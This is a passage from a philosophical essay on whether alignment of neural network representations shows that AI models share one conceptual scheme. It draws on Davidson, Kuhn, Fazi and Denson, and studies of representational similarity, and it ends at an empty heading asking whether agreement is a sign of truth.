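Two people could accept the same kernel and still sort the items differently. Copernicus similarly changed which bodies counted as planets without changing the recorded position of any light in the sky. Step 2 of the convergence argument holds that alignment of representations is agreement in concepts, so its defenders have to explain why similar kernels should imply shared concepts.

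### The same distances with different boundaries

Suppose seven paint chips run from green to blue in equal steps, and two networks both represent them as the points 1 to 7 on a line. The distances between chips are the same in both networks, so every measure of alignment gives a perfect score. The first network's output layer labels positions below 3.5 "green" and those above it "blue". The second network's boundary is at 5.5, so the two networks label chips 4 and 5 differently. Nobody could predict this from the distances, because the boundary depends on the weights of the output layer.

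*Not all solutions are created equal* proves more generally that two-layer linear networks can have the same hidden representations but compute different functions, because they can differ only in the second layer. In simulations, the researchers predicted one network's hidden vectors from another's by linear regression, much as neuroscientists do when they compare networks with brains. On average, the predictions were only slightly more accurate for two networks that computed the same function than for two that computed different ones. Accuracy depended more on whether the networks also encoded information that their tasks did not require.

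Most things are not spaced as evenly as these chips. If a network puts dogs in one cluster and goldfish in another, with nothing in between, the gap is the obvious place for a boundary, and the boundary's exact position within it makes no difference. Clear gaps in a kernel are therefore some evidence of a model's categories, but a model need not have a category boundary at every gap. If dogs, wolves and goldfish form three clusters, one model might have a category for each, while another might have only two, canines and fish.

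### Different distances with the same boundaries

Models can also share categories without being aligned. Suppose one network represents three items as A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2). A second network stretches the first axis threefold, which moves B to (3, 0) but leaves A and C in place.

| Pair | Distance in the first network | Distance in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 3 |
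| A and C | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 2.24 | 3.61 |

A's nearest neighbour is B in the first network and C in the second. Yet straight lines can still divide the items in all the same ways, because the line ax + by = c in the first network becomes (a/3)x + by = c in the second, with the same items on each side. For example, B is separated from A and C by x = 0.5 in the first network and by x = 1.5 in the second. The next layer can compensate for the stretching, as in the earlier example of the dog, the cat and the wolf, so the outputs need not change.

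*Not all solutions are created equal* contains a more extreme case. The researchers took a linear network that had learned where various items belong in a hierarchy, and chose weights that arranged its hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs. They then trained a non-linear network to recognise handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden vectors for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, while keeping all its classifications of the training images the same. Good performance on new data does not rule out such arrangements either, since they proved that a linear network can minimise its error on a second dataset even when the similarities between its hidden vectors reveal nothing about the task.

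Ordinary training is unlikely to produce elephants, so a defender of step 2 can reply that kernels and categories may correspond fairly closely in the networks developers actually build, even if one can in principle vary without the other. That may be right, but showing it requires evidence about how those networks use their representations, which a kernel does not provide.

### What paired inputs leave open

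Pairing each photograph with its caption determines which point in one model corresponds to which point in the other. Distances alone may not determine this. Without labels on the paint chips, matching the greenest chip in one network with the bluest in the other would fit the distances just as well as the correct match.

The pairing does not determine what either point represents. A vision model's vector for a photograph of a dog might stand for the dog, for a texture like fur, or for the kind of picture people take of their pets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a related example of identical twins, Judy and Trudy. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it.

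This suggests that a vector is about whatever causes it. But Landau and Keren use Fodor's example of a badly lit horse to argue that a state caused by dogs, drawings of dogs and badly lit horses would then be about all three. The network would therefore not be mistaken in responding to the horse. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The same reasoning would make every other apparent mistake a correct application of a wider concept.

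Counting only causes under normal conditions would exclude bad light. But dogs in good light also produce a particular pattern of pixels every time, so we still need a reason to say that the state is about dogs rather than the pattern or dogs in good light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have no agreed way to separate the causes that determine what a state is about from its other causes.

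Two models might therefore both place the badly lit horse among the dogs, one by mistake and the other because it has a wider concept that includes the horse, and their kernels would be identical.

This problem is separate from Gröger and colleagues' finding that chance can inflate similarity scores, although Landau and Keren connect the two. A shuffled baseline can rule out chance, but it cannot show whether either model is responding to dogs or only to something that usually appears with them.

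### How use could determine content

Landau and Keren favor the view that a state's content depends on what the system uses it for. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed an influential version of this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates with a frog. The frog's visual system produces a signal when something small, dark and moving passes, and the prey-catching system responds by shooting out the tongue. This response helped the frog's ancestors survive when the signal coincided with food. On Millikan's view, the signal is therefore about frog food, and it is wrong if the passing object is a pellet, because a signal can have a function and fail to perform it.

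Neural networks have no ancestors in this sense. But in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea allows that learning with feedback can also give an internal state a function. If training preserved a state because it helped a network classify dogs correctly, the state could be about dogs, and its response to the badly lit horse would be an error.

This answer, applied strictly, could be a problem for the convergence argument. Training rewards a language model for predicting words, and rewards some vision models for reconstructing hidden patches of pictures. One might conclude that the language model's states are about text and the vision model's are about pixels. Their kernels could then be very similar even though their states were about entirely different things.

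In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) examines this worry for models that have learned only from text. He describes Bender and Koller's thought experiment about a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to continue other people's messages. It can send a sensible reply about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the word with one. Some researchers respond that the structure of a language model matches the structure of the world. For example, Abdou and colleagues found a modest match between how language models arrange colour words and how people perceive the colours.

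Williams argues that such a match is not enough for a model to represent colours, because almost any structure matches many others in some respect. A match helps to determine what a model represents only if the model exploits it, so that the match explains the model's success at some task. The match with colours might be a coincidence or a side effect of a match with something else. If people use "turquoise" and "teal" in similar sentences, a model may place the words close together for that reason, and this similarity in usage may explain everything the model does with them. Williams still takes seriously the possibility that text-only models represent things outside text.

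Shea gives a good example of a structure that isn't exploited. Honeybees dance to tell each other where to find nectar, and similar dances stand for similar directions. But a bee decides where to fly from the one dance it follows, without comparing it with others, so the similarities between dances play no part in its decision. Rats do seem to exploit this kind of structure. They have place cells, which are brain cells that respond to particular locations, and the links between these cells correspond to distances. Some models of route planning suggest that rats use these links to find a short path.

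Most kernels look more like the bee dances. Researchers take a model's vectors for a caption about a dog and a caption about a wolf, then calculate the similarity themselves. The model may never compare the two. The similarity can still be useful, because a systematic arrangement lets later layers treat new inputs sensibly, just as a slightly inaccurate dance still sends bees in roughly the right direction. Transformers also compare transformed vectors of words within a single text when they compute attention. But researchers cannot tell from a kernel of separate inputs which of its similarities the model uses, if any.

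Researchers could test this by changing a representation and checking how the model's answers change. Williams describes work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that activity along certain directions in language models follows the order of historical events. Researchers could move a model's vector for a battle along such a direction and check whether the model now gives a later date. A more demanding test would check whether the model also changes its answers about who could have fought there. If the matching change in a second model had the same effects, the two models would share some inferences as well as a similar geometry. Researchers would still need a task on which success depended on the events themselves to show that the models represent history and not only what people write about it.

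### Similar representations and different reasoning

Usama and Chang's paper comes closer than most alignment studies to testing how models use their representations. Besides comparing trained and untrained language models on their 800 problems, the researchers found that the trained models were, overall, less alike when they succeeded. The average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The models' nearest neighbours also overlapped more on the hard problems (0.645) than on the easy ones (0.584). The pattern was much the same when the researchers added two models with 70 billion parameters or more.

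This counts against reading alignment as a sign that models have grasped something correctly. The result does vary a good deal by subject, however.

| Benchmark | Subject | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Science | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA | Popular misconceptions | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | +0.007 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | −0.122 |

The four differences average about 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all the problems are pooled. Part of the overall effect may therefore come from different mixes of benchmarks in the hard and easy groups. The width effect makes CKA unreliable for groups of a couple of hundred problems, so the nearest-neighbour result is better evidence.

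Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is different because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. Other subjects may allow several good lines of reasoning. If so, how much conceptual schemes can differ depends on the subject, which is an attractive idea for pluralists. But Usama and Chang proposed this explanation after seeing the results. They suggest testing it on formal logic, which should behave like mathematics if the explanation is right.

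Usama and Chang also compared the models before and after what they call the decision stage. They divided each network at the first layer where a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's vectors, could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models are similar in how they encode a problem but not in how they answer it.

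That would matter because the inferences that connect concepts are part of a conceptual scheme. But all these vectors come from the last piece of the prompt, before the model has produced any of its answer. The later layers are preparing the first piece of that answer, and the models have different vocabularies, so some of the divergence may be in wording rather than reasoning. Elsewhere in the paper, the CKA for deep layers is 0.917, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the two comparisons cover quite different layers.

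In their third test, Usama and Chang examined whether models share information about when they will be right. They trained a probe to predict from one model's vectors whether that model would be correct, then applied the probe to another model. It was right 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the shared information added only about three percentage points. The probe may also have detected how hard a problem was, which would predict success for most models.

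When Usama and Chang removed the information that models share from a model's vectors, only 1.5% of its answers changed. That test was very limited because it used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. On problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed. They infer that the shared information has little influence on what models do.

The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. It removed information about whether a model would succeed, which is not the information the model needs to solve the problem. A pupil's frown may reveal that she is about to get a sum wrong, but stopping the frown would not correct the sum. The method also assumes that a linear formula can find the relevant information, and Usama and Chang acknowledge that non-linear effects could change the result. A better test would remove the information two models share about the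 content of a problem, such as which quantity to subtract from which, and check whether both start making the same mistakes.

### Sharing a scheme to some degree

A defender of the convergence argument can accept all this and weaken step 2. If two speakers share a scheme only when all their boundaries and inferences match, hardly any two people share one, and pluralism becomes true for an uninteresting reason. It is more sensible to say that schemes can be more or less alike. Researchers have long compared neural systems by degree of similarity, as Laakso and Cottrell (1998) did with systems' representations in *How Can I Know What You Think?*. Alignment would then measure one part of a scheme, and the defender can argue that this part matters most for learning and communication.

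The earlier examples support this. Suppose a teacher points to item A and calls it a "dax". A learner who extends new words to the nearest item will apply the word to B in the first network and to C in the stretched one. Every straight division of the items is still possible after the stretching, but the learner would try a different one first. Two learners who find the same items similar can therefore arrive at the same concept from fewer examples.

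Shared similarities also make disagreements easier to repair. The two networks already give the same labels to five of the seven paint chips. If the first network learns from the second that chip 5 is green, it can infer that chip 4 is green too, because chip 4 lies between chip 5 and the chips it already labels green. If it arranged the chips quite differently, it might have to learn about each one separately.

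Shea concludes that people probably rely on distances between patterns of brain activity when they compare objects. He draws on a study by Charest and colleagues in which the pattern of similarities in a person's brain activity predicted the peculiarities of that person's own similarity judgements. Researchers could test language models in the same way, by asking each model which of three things is the odd one out. If a model's own kernel predicted its unusual choices better than other models' kernels did, that would suggest the model uses the similarities its kernel records.

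This is the defender's best reply, and it makes alignment relevant to conceptual schemes without treating it as all there is to them. But if similarity is the most important part of a scheme, and schemes can differ by degrees, then a vision model and a language model that share fewer than two of ten nearest neighbours have somewhat different schemes. The defender can no longer use the models' partial agreement to reject actual pluralism outright.

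It is also hard to say how much each part of a scheme should count. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers agreed that Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn were planets, and disagreed only about the Sun, the Moon and the Earth. These three were a very small fraction of everything they could classify, so their schemes were almost the same by a count of items. But reclassifying those three meant accepting that the Earth moves, and much of the astronomers' physics depended on it standing still.

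## Do rival conceptual schemes make sense at all?

The convergence argument and the pluralist objections to it both depend on the assumption that it makes sense to speak of two systems having different conceptual schemes. Davidson (1974) denies this in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. His argument seems to help those who reject plural schemes, but it also undermines the claim that all models share a single scheme.

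### From schemes to languages

Davidson starts by identifying schemes with languages. Speakers of English and Italian can share a scheme because the two languages translate into each other, so strictly, a scheme corresponds to a set of intertranslatable languages. Two people have different schemes only if their languages can't be translated into each other. He thinks it would be worse to suppose that the mind has its own categories in addition to those of its language, because it would then contain two organising systems and we would have to ask which took precedence.

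New vocabulary alone does not make a new scheme. Davidson imagines a minister who orders people to talk about bodily states instead of emotions and thoughts. The minister cannot tell from the new phrases whether anyone's concepts have changed, since people may use them just as they used the old words. Davidson suggests that Kuhn's scientists, who supposedly live in different worlds before and after a revolution, may likewise be "only words apart".

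So a difference of scheme requires a real failure of translation, which could be total or partial. Davidson believes that any evidence that we could not interpret some activity would also be evidence that the activity was not speech, which would rule out total failure. But he admits that so far this only makes translatability part of the definition of language, and he wants to establish it by argument.

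Davidson also considers how an untranslatable language might arise by small steps. Saturnian translates into English, and Plutonian translates into Saturnian, but the differences add up, so Plutonian does not translate into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them. This is a fair question, but it shows only that we might lack good evidence about Plutonian, not that Plutonian isn't a language.

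### Organising and fitting

Anyone who believes in untranslatable schemes needs a way to recognise a language without translating it. The usual proposal is that a language stands in a certain relation to something outside all schemes, either the world or experience. Davidson calls this division between a scheme and its neutral content the third dogma of empiricism, after the two that Quine attacked in 1951. In the two main metaphors he finds for the relation, schemes either organise the content or fit it.

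Someone told to organise a closet itself, and not the shoes and shirts in it, would not know what to do. Organising requires several things to arrange, so a language that organises the world must already pick out things in it. If our language picks out the same things, we have enough in common to start translating. The same problem arises if a language is said to organise experience, because we would have to divide experience into familiar events such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe.

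A kernel is a good example of organising in this sense. One network can place the dog nearer to the cat and another can place it nearer to the wolf, and we understand the difference because both networks arrange the same three animals. Davidson doesn't object to such differences. He accepts that one language may have a simple word with no matching word in another, as long as the two languages pick out mostly the same objects.

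The metaphor of fitting applies to whole sentences and theories, which fit experience if the evidence bears them out. Davidson argues that fitting all possible evidence, past, present and future, is the same as being true, although a theory can fit all the evidence collected so far and still be false. A scheme different from ours would then be "largely true but not translatable".

To rule this out, Davidson uses Alfred Tarski's work on truth. Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to give the conditions under which each of its sentences is true. A theory for German, for example, would tell us that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement translates the German sentence into English. Davidson thinks Tarski's requirement captures our best understanding of truth, and concludes that we cannot understand truth in a language apart from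 translation into one we know.

This is the most contestable step. Tarski's requirement is a test for theories of truth that we state in our own language, and it may not follow that we could state every truth. We can also have evidence that something is a language before anyone translates it. Scholars recognised Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, as writing decades before anyone could read it. Davidson could reply that Linear B turned out to be translatable, but the scholars' reasons for calling it writing did not depend on having a translation.

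### Partial failure and the principle of charity

Partial failure of translation looks more promising for pluralists, because we can use the part of a language we can translate as a background for describing the rest. Davidson objects that we cannot separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs.

Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if they have good eyesight and a clear view, they probably use the word "yawl" differently from you. You have to work out what your friend means and what they believe at the same time, because each depends on the other.

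When we begin interpreting a stranger's language, we know only which sentences the stranger accepts as true. We can start only by assuming that most of those sentences are true by our own standards, and choosing translations that fit that assumption. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson holds that we cannot interpret anyone without it. We can still disagree with the stranger, but only if we agree about much else.

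Suppose a speaker calls chips 4 to 7 of the seven paint chips "blue", while we use the word only for chips 6 and 7. We can say that the speaker shares our concept and is wrong about chips 4 and 5, or that the speaker has a wider concept and is right about all four. Charity favours the wider concept. Now suppose the speaker also insists that nothing blue is the colour of grass, and chip 4 is that colour. This claim is false if the speaker has the wider concept. It is true if the speaker has ours, but then the speaker is wrong about chips 4 and 5. Either way, the speaker is wrong about something, and Davidson holds that no general principle or evidence can force us to locate the difference in concepts rather than beliefs.

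Davidson may be right that there is no sharp line, but many useful distinctions have unclear cases. He himself uses simplicity and explicable error to decide about the yawl. Researchers also have more evidence about a network than the sentences it produces. They can show it the badly lit horse again in daylight and see whether it still responds as it does to dogs. If it stops, a mistake is the better explanation, but if it responds that way to every horse, a wider concept becomes more plausible. The argument from charity therefore shows that a difference in concepts is harder to identify, but it doesn't show that such a difference makes no sense.

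### Neither many schemes nor one

Davidson says it would be "equally wrong" to announce that all speakers share one scheme, because if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes differ, we cannot intelligibly say that they are one either. Near the start of the paper he remarks that "even monotheists have religion", meaning that philosophers who believe in a single scheme are still influenced by the idea of schemes.

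This creates a dilemma for the convergence argument. If Davidson is right, the fourth step, that models do not have plural conceptual schemes, is not a discovery. The earlier probability examples depended on how likely models would be to agree if plural schemes were possible. If talk of plural schemes has no content, that probability does not exist, and no alignment score can count against the hypothesis. The claim that all models share one scheme has the same problem.

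If Davidson is wrong, it makes sense to ask whether models have different schemes, and the evidence about architecture, shared data and the use of representations bears on the answer. But a defender of the convergence argument can then no longer cite Davidson to make up for gaps in that evidence.

If "rival schemes" is a contradiction, like "round square", then logic alone guarantees that there are no rival schemes. This is not quite Davidson's complaint, which is that we have found no intelligible basis for calling schemes different. The defender might still adopt this reading to make "there are no rival schemes" true, but the experiments would then be irrelevant, because the claim would be true even if the models disagreed about everything.

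The same applies to scheme relativism. Davidson rejects the idea that truth is relative to a scheme, but he keeps objective truth. His argument doesn't depend on who agrees with whom, so if it works, convergence adds nothing to it.

Whichever side of the dilemma we accept, models can still differ in smaller ways. We can still ask whether one model counts the Sun as a planet and another does not, and what each infers from that. Davidson would advise us to describe such differences without the word "scheme", or at least without assuming that the word explains anything. A pluralist who claims only that models differ locally can take this advice and give up little.

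### Do alignment scores assume a common scheme?

Davidson also points out that talk of different points of view makes sense only if there is a common coordinate system on which to plot them, which would make the views at least partly comparable. Alignment scores seem to need something similar, because researchers have to pair each photograph with its caption to compute them. This parallel is an inference, since Davidson was writing about languages, not vectors, and we should check how far it holds.

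Pairing the inputs assumes that the two models receive inputs about the same things and that someone can tell which inputs belong together. It does not assume that the models arrange those things alike, since the score can still come out at the level of chance. But it does assume a common list of items, which is roughly what Davidson thinks every intelligible contrast needs.

Researchers who pair a photograph of a dog with a caption also take a side in a dispute about meaning. Bergström explains in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism* that Quine tied the meaning of simple observation sentences to the triggering of a person's sensory receptors, while Davidson tied it to events farther out in the world, such as a rabbit running past. Two people can see the same rabbit, but they can't share the stimulation because each has their own receptors. The difference is greater between an image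 model and a text model, because one receives pixels and the other receives codes for pieces of words. If we looked only at these inputs, we would have no basis for pairing them. Researchers pair them through the dog that both concern, which is Davidson's approach.

But many things lie on the causal path to a photograph, including the light, the lawn and the camera. Bergström notes that for Davidson the relevant cause is the one salient to speakers and their interpreters. In a captioned dataset, it is the one that was salient to the caption writer. The common coordinates therefore come from people, and if a model divided scenes into quite different items, the table would have no rows for them.

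A model like that might score no better than one with random vectors. This resembles the worry that evidence of an untranslatable language would also be evidence that there was no language. But researchers can also check whether the model succeeds at anything. If it planned routes well and still had a chance-level score, it would clearly have learned something. Davidson could answer that we recognise its success only because we understand the task and can interpret its moves, so the model is not untranslatable as a whole. That is a good answer, but it allows the model's internal arrangement to differ from that of other models to any degree.

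Methods that work without pairs weaken the parallel further. Lample and colleagues matched words across languages without a dictionary, so they discovered the correspondence between items instead of supplying it. They still had to assume that a linear map connected the two sets of word vectors, and they needed human translations to confirm that they had found the right one. But the attempt could have failed, so they found at least part of the comparability rather than assuming it.

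### Learning a language without translating it

Kuhn's reply disputes Davidson's first step, the test of translation. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalls that he and Paul Feyerabend had both claimed that one cannot always define all of an old theory's terms in the vocabulary of the new one. According to Melogno (2020), Kuhn introduced a distinction between interpretation and translation that year partly to answer Davidson and Putnam. We can learn to understand a language as children do, but this does not guarantee that we can translate it into the language we already speak.

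In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) borrows an example from the linguist John Lyons. French has several words for floor coverings, including "tapis", "paillasson" and "carpette", but none covers exactly what "mat" covers in English. Whenever "the cat sat on the mat" is true, some French sentence describes the situation correctly, but no single French sentence is true in exactly the same situations. An English speaker can still learn to use all three French words perfectly. Kuhn says that such learning produces "bilinguals, not translators", and that bilinguals must keep track of which community they are talking to.

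Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes how passages in Aristotle's physics look absurd until one realises that the word usually translated as "motion" covers every change with two end points, not only change of place. The historian discovers this by assuming that Aristotle was not talking nonsense. This charity leads Kuhn to attribute different concepts to Aristotle instead of a large number of silly beliefs.

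Davidson objected that Kuhn is "brilliant" at describing what things were like before a revolution, but does so in modern language. Kuhn can answer that the historian uses modern English to teach the old vocabulary, which is different from translating each old sentence into a modern one. He also allows us to add the old terms to our own language, provided we keep them separate and reserve them for a special purpose. For example, we could use the term "Ptolemaic planet" as long as we did not treat it as another kind of object within Copernican astronomy.

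This reply refutes the claim that a different scheme must be unintelligible. But it does so by making the difference modest, and Davidson already accepted mismatches as modest as the one over mats. McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn's thesis was always local, rather than weakened later. If so, much of Davidson's case against total failure of translation never applied to Kuhn, and their remaining dispute is about whether a local mismatch should be called a different scheme.

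An adapter that maps one neural network's vectors into another's works a little like a translation manual, while further training works more like learning the language. If a simple adapter fails, the second network could still learn to use what the first computes, but its success would not show that the two had the same scheme all along.

Kuhn also questions the link between schemes and languages. He describes a scheme as what a mind must have before it can form beliefs, and he thinks animals had something like this before language existed. If he is right, a vision model could in principle have a conceptual scheme. On Davidson's view, a model without language has no scheme, so it can neither share one with a language model nor have a rival one. The most striking evidence for convergence, which comes from comparing vision models with language models, would then be irrelevant to conceptual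 schemes.

### Evidence, truth and concepts beyond our reach

Quine answered Davidson in "On the Very Idea of a Third Dogma". According to Bergström, Quine agreed that empiricism fails as a theory of truth, since fitting experience is not what makes a sentence true, but he kept it as a theory of evidence. He held that our beliefs still depend on what reaches our senses, and that without this connection science would only be a search for internal coherence. Bergström thinks a real disagreement remains, because Davidson seems to reject the empiricist theory of evidence as well.

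Quine's distinction suits neural networks well, because a developer can list every input a network received during training and separate it from the weights the network ended up with. The claim that two networks organised the same data differently therefore makes sense, and it gives actual pluralism a clear meaning that Davidson's argument about truth does not remove. It does not support scheme relativism, because it concerns how the networks reached their predictions, not what makes the predictions true.

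*Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* (2009) objects that Davidson treats every distinction between scheme and content as the Kantian one, in which no concept has yet been applied to the content. Pluralists need not accept that picture. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers could both describe lights moving across the night sky in ordinary words. Those descriptions used concepts but were neutral between the two theories, which is enough for us to say that the astronomers classified the same things differently.

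Thomas Nagel raised a different objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He thought Davidson made what exists depend on what we could conceive. Nagel imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not grasp much of what adults know about the world, and if one of them used Davidson's argument to dismiss the concepts involved, they would be wrong. We may be in the same position relative to more intelligent beings.

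*Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* suggests a reply for Davidson. A child may know every word in a sentence and still be unable to grasp the truth it expresses. Perhaps our language can also express truths we are not clever enough to understand, so that every truth is translatable into it. This is plausible for a child who has learned the words from adults, but less so for a whole community of nine-year-olds, who might never have invented them.

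Nagel's case also exposes a gap in Davidson's argument, which mentions asymmetrical failures of translation only to set them aside. The adults can translate what the children say, but not vice versa. A very capable model might stand in the same relation to a weak one, or to us. That would show that schemes can differ between minds of unequal ability, but it wouldn't support possible pluralism, which concerns models of equal ability. A universalist would also expect the children to acquire the adults' concepts if they could grow up.

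### Does a language model have a world of its own?

Denson and Fazi have argued about what Davidson's essay implies for language models. The exchange began with *The Computational Search for Unity* (Fazi 2024), which argues that a language model unifies its many internal representations into a reality of its own. Fazi holds that this reality is distinct from the world because the model has no senses and its words do not refer to things outside it. The model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with memories of childhood summers by the Mediterranean. Fazi does not regard the model's language as fake, and thinks we should study it in its own terms instead of measuring it against ours.

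Denson agrees that the model produces real language, and uses this to argue against the idea of a separate world. If we can understand the model's sentences, they translate into ours, and we have no basis for assigning them to another scheme. Even when we complain about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models produce, we assume a common world. We can call a sentence about a non-existent book false only if we take it to be about books.

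Davidson's interpreter relies on a speaker's beliefs, and Denson does not think language models have any. He suggests that the interpreter can rely instead on the beliefs of the people who wrote the training data. Training breaks the link between any one belief and any one output, but together those beliefs still shape the model's writing and connect it to the world the writers lived in. Denson's proposal is a reasonable extension of Davidson, though it gives up his account of how interpretation gets started. It also implies that models inherit the common world from people, so it offers no independent evidence that models found that world themselves.

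In reply, Fazi denies being a relativist and says Davidson misrepresented Kuhn and Feyerabend, who did not think incommensurable views were impossible to compare. Fazi also rejects Davidson's treatment of interpretation as translation, arguing that people and models exchange text without necessarily exchanging its meaning, so there is "no shared ontology to assume here, only shared tokens", the units of text that a model processes. A hallucination is an error for the human reader, but the model has continued the text in a probable way, as it always does. Fazi concludes that there are three worlds, one human, one machine, and a third that humans and machines have to build together, much as we would with visitors from another planet.

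Denson's argument about what models write is stronger than Fazi's. Fazi is right that a hallucinated citation can be probable text, but goes too far in suggesting that coherence with the model's own encodings is the only standard that applies to the model. Training corrects a model whenever it predicts the wrong word, and the right word comes from a text that somebody outside the model wrote.

Denson's argument has less force against differences inside the model. Denson says that turning words into vectors is not translation, so there is no failure of translation and little reason to credit the model with a scheme of its own. But Fazi's claim is about how the model organises its vectors, and it doesn't depend on vectors being a language. Researchers can at least partly measure whether two such organisations differ.

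The alignment results are difficult to explain on a strict version of Fazi's view. If a language model's world were entirely closed, we would not expect its arrangement of captions to match a vision model's arrangement of photographs more often than chance. Fazi could reply that both arrangements come from the same human habits, and that a match in structure does not amount to reference. Convergence among language models is not a problem for the view, because Fazi counts one world for all of them, and they could become more alike without that world becoming more like ours.

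## Which forms of relativism would survive full convergence?

Present models are far from full agreement. But the convergence argument also depends on a claim about what agreement would prove, and we can examine that claim by supposing that models agree completely.

Suppose that all capable models agreed on how similar any two items are, on any test set and at every scale, and that this agreement was not an artefact of measurement. Suppose too that, contrary to Davidson, it makes sense to speak of rival schemes. This convergence would then affect actual pluralism, possible pluralism and scheme relativism very differently.

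### If no two capable models disagreed

Full convergence would remove most of the support for actual pluralism, because models would no longer group the same items in different ways. A pluralist could still look for differences in boundaries or inferences, since models can represent the same similarities between items and differ in these. To give the convergence argument its best chance, we can suppose that the models agree here too. They all call the same paint chips green and draw the same conclusions from the claim that the Earth is a planet. Actual pluralism would then be false of capable models.

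Possible pluralism is harder to refute, because one capable model with a different scheme would make it true, even if nobody ever built that model. Suppose researchers drew 100 models at random from all possible capable models, and all 100 agreed. If 3% of possible models had a different scheme, the chance of drawing none of them would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The researchers could be fairly confident that the share was below 3%, but even 1% would make possible pluralism true. Nobody can draw this sample, though. Nearly all existing models learn by gradient descent from material that people recorded, so their agreement is evidence about models of that kind.

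A theorem could cover models that nobody has built. The most relevant one concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA learns from pairs of related inputs, called views, such as two crops of one photograph. It predicts the vector of one view from the vector of the other. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that JEPAs of different modalities align if developers choose suitable views for both. The choice matters in practice. On the same collection of text, a JEPA with good views needed 21.6 million training samples to reach the level of alignment that next-word prediction reached with 900 million.

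*Platonic Reasoning* (2026) points out that, for most modalities, nobody knows which views are good. Its method starts from a trained model of another modality, the anchor, and pairs inputs more often when the anchor represents them as more similar. The anchors include networks that reconstruct hidden parts of their inputs and networks that predict the next step of a simulation.

A universalist can welcome the theorem, but it makes convergence depend on the views. Suppose one anchor puts the dog nearest the cat and another puts it nearest the wolf. If the new data contained information about both similarities, the same method should pull a network towards either arrangement, depending on the anchor. The two resulting networks might not be equally capable, so this doesn't prove that pluralism is possible. But it shows how models could agree because their developers paired the data in similar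 ways.

### Five claims about shared structure

Scheme relativism is a claim about truth, so refuting both kinds of pluralism would not refute it unless agreement is a sign of correctness. Ramidi and Scharp make this gap between agreement and correctness easier to see by separating five theses. They argue that Huh and colleagues defend all five without clearly distinguishing them.

| Thesis | Claim | Which other theses it requires |
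|---|---|---|
| Shared | Representations from different languages and modalities have a common structure | None |
| Growing | The common structure is growing | Shared |
| Accurate | The common structure accurately represents the world | Shared |
| Increasingly accurate | Its accuracy is increasing | Shared, accurate |
| Fundamental | It represents the fundamental structure of reality | Shared, accurate |

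The common structure could become more accurate without growing, for example if all models corrected the same mistake at once. It could also be accurate without being fundamental. In the table, increasing accuracy requires accuracy, but this holds only if "accurate" means accurate to some degree. A clock that was an hour slow and is now half an hour slow has become more accurate, but it is still wrong. This matters because Huh and colleagues support their claim about reality partly by showing that better-aligned models do better on tests, and models can improve in this way and still have large errors.

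Full convergence would establish the shared thesis and, if alignment had risen to that point, the growing thesis. It would not establish the other three, because models can agree closely while missing the same information. The chemistry models did this when researchers tested them on unfamiliar molecules.

Ramidi and Scharp's example of dragons shows that accuracy is separate from convergence. If convergence were complete, every model would put "dragon" in the same place among the serpents and monsters. The word's entries in the kernel would look much like those for "crocodile", and nobody could tell from the numbers that only one of the two animals exists. Ramidi and Scharp go too far when they say that Huh and colleagues' framework cannot even model such a case because it treats data as observations of events, since telling a story about a dragon is also an event. But on that interpretation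 the models agree about stories, which is not evidence that dragons exist.

The other main example comes from John Locke. If you put one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then move both to water at room temperature, the water will feel cold to the first hand and hot to the second. If everybody had warmed both hands beforehand, they would all agree that the water felt cold, and their agreement would depend on the state of their hands as well as on the water.

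A scale of measurement can have the same effect. Ramidi and Scharp point out that a rise from 5°C to 10°C looks like a doubling, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 41° to 50°, is an increase of about a fifth. If all texts used Celsius, all models might agree that a 10°C day was twice as hot as a 5°C day. They would also agree that it was hotter, which is true on either scale. Physicists can even give the ratio a meaning by measuring from absolute zero, which makes the 10°C day less than 2% hotter. So we can find out which parts of a description depend on a convention, but not by counting how many people use Celsius.

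Ramidi and Scharp use these examples against the fundamental thesis, but a relativist has to do more than refute that thesis. Planets are presumably not fundamental, yet a realist can hold that Copernicus was right to count the Earth as one. To reject scheme relativism, the realist has to show that one scheme is accurate in a way its rivals are not.

Landau and Keren note that one can read the Platonic hypothesis modestly, as the claim that models approach a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations. This reading leaves open what the underlying reality is like. But Huh and colleagues also appeal to convergent realism about science, which might supply the premise the convergence argument lacks.

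### Is agreement a sign of truth?

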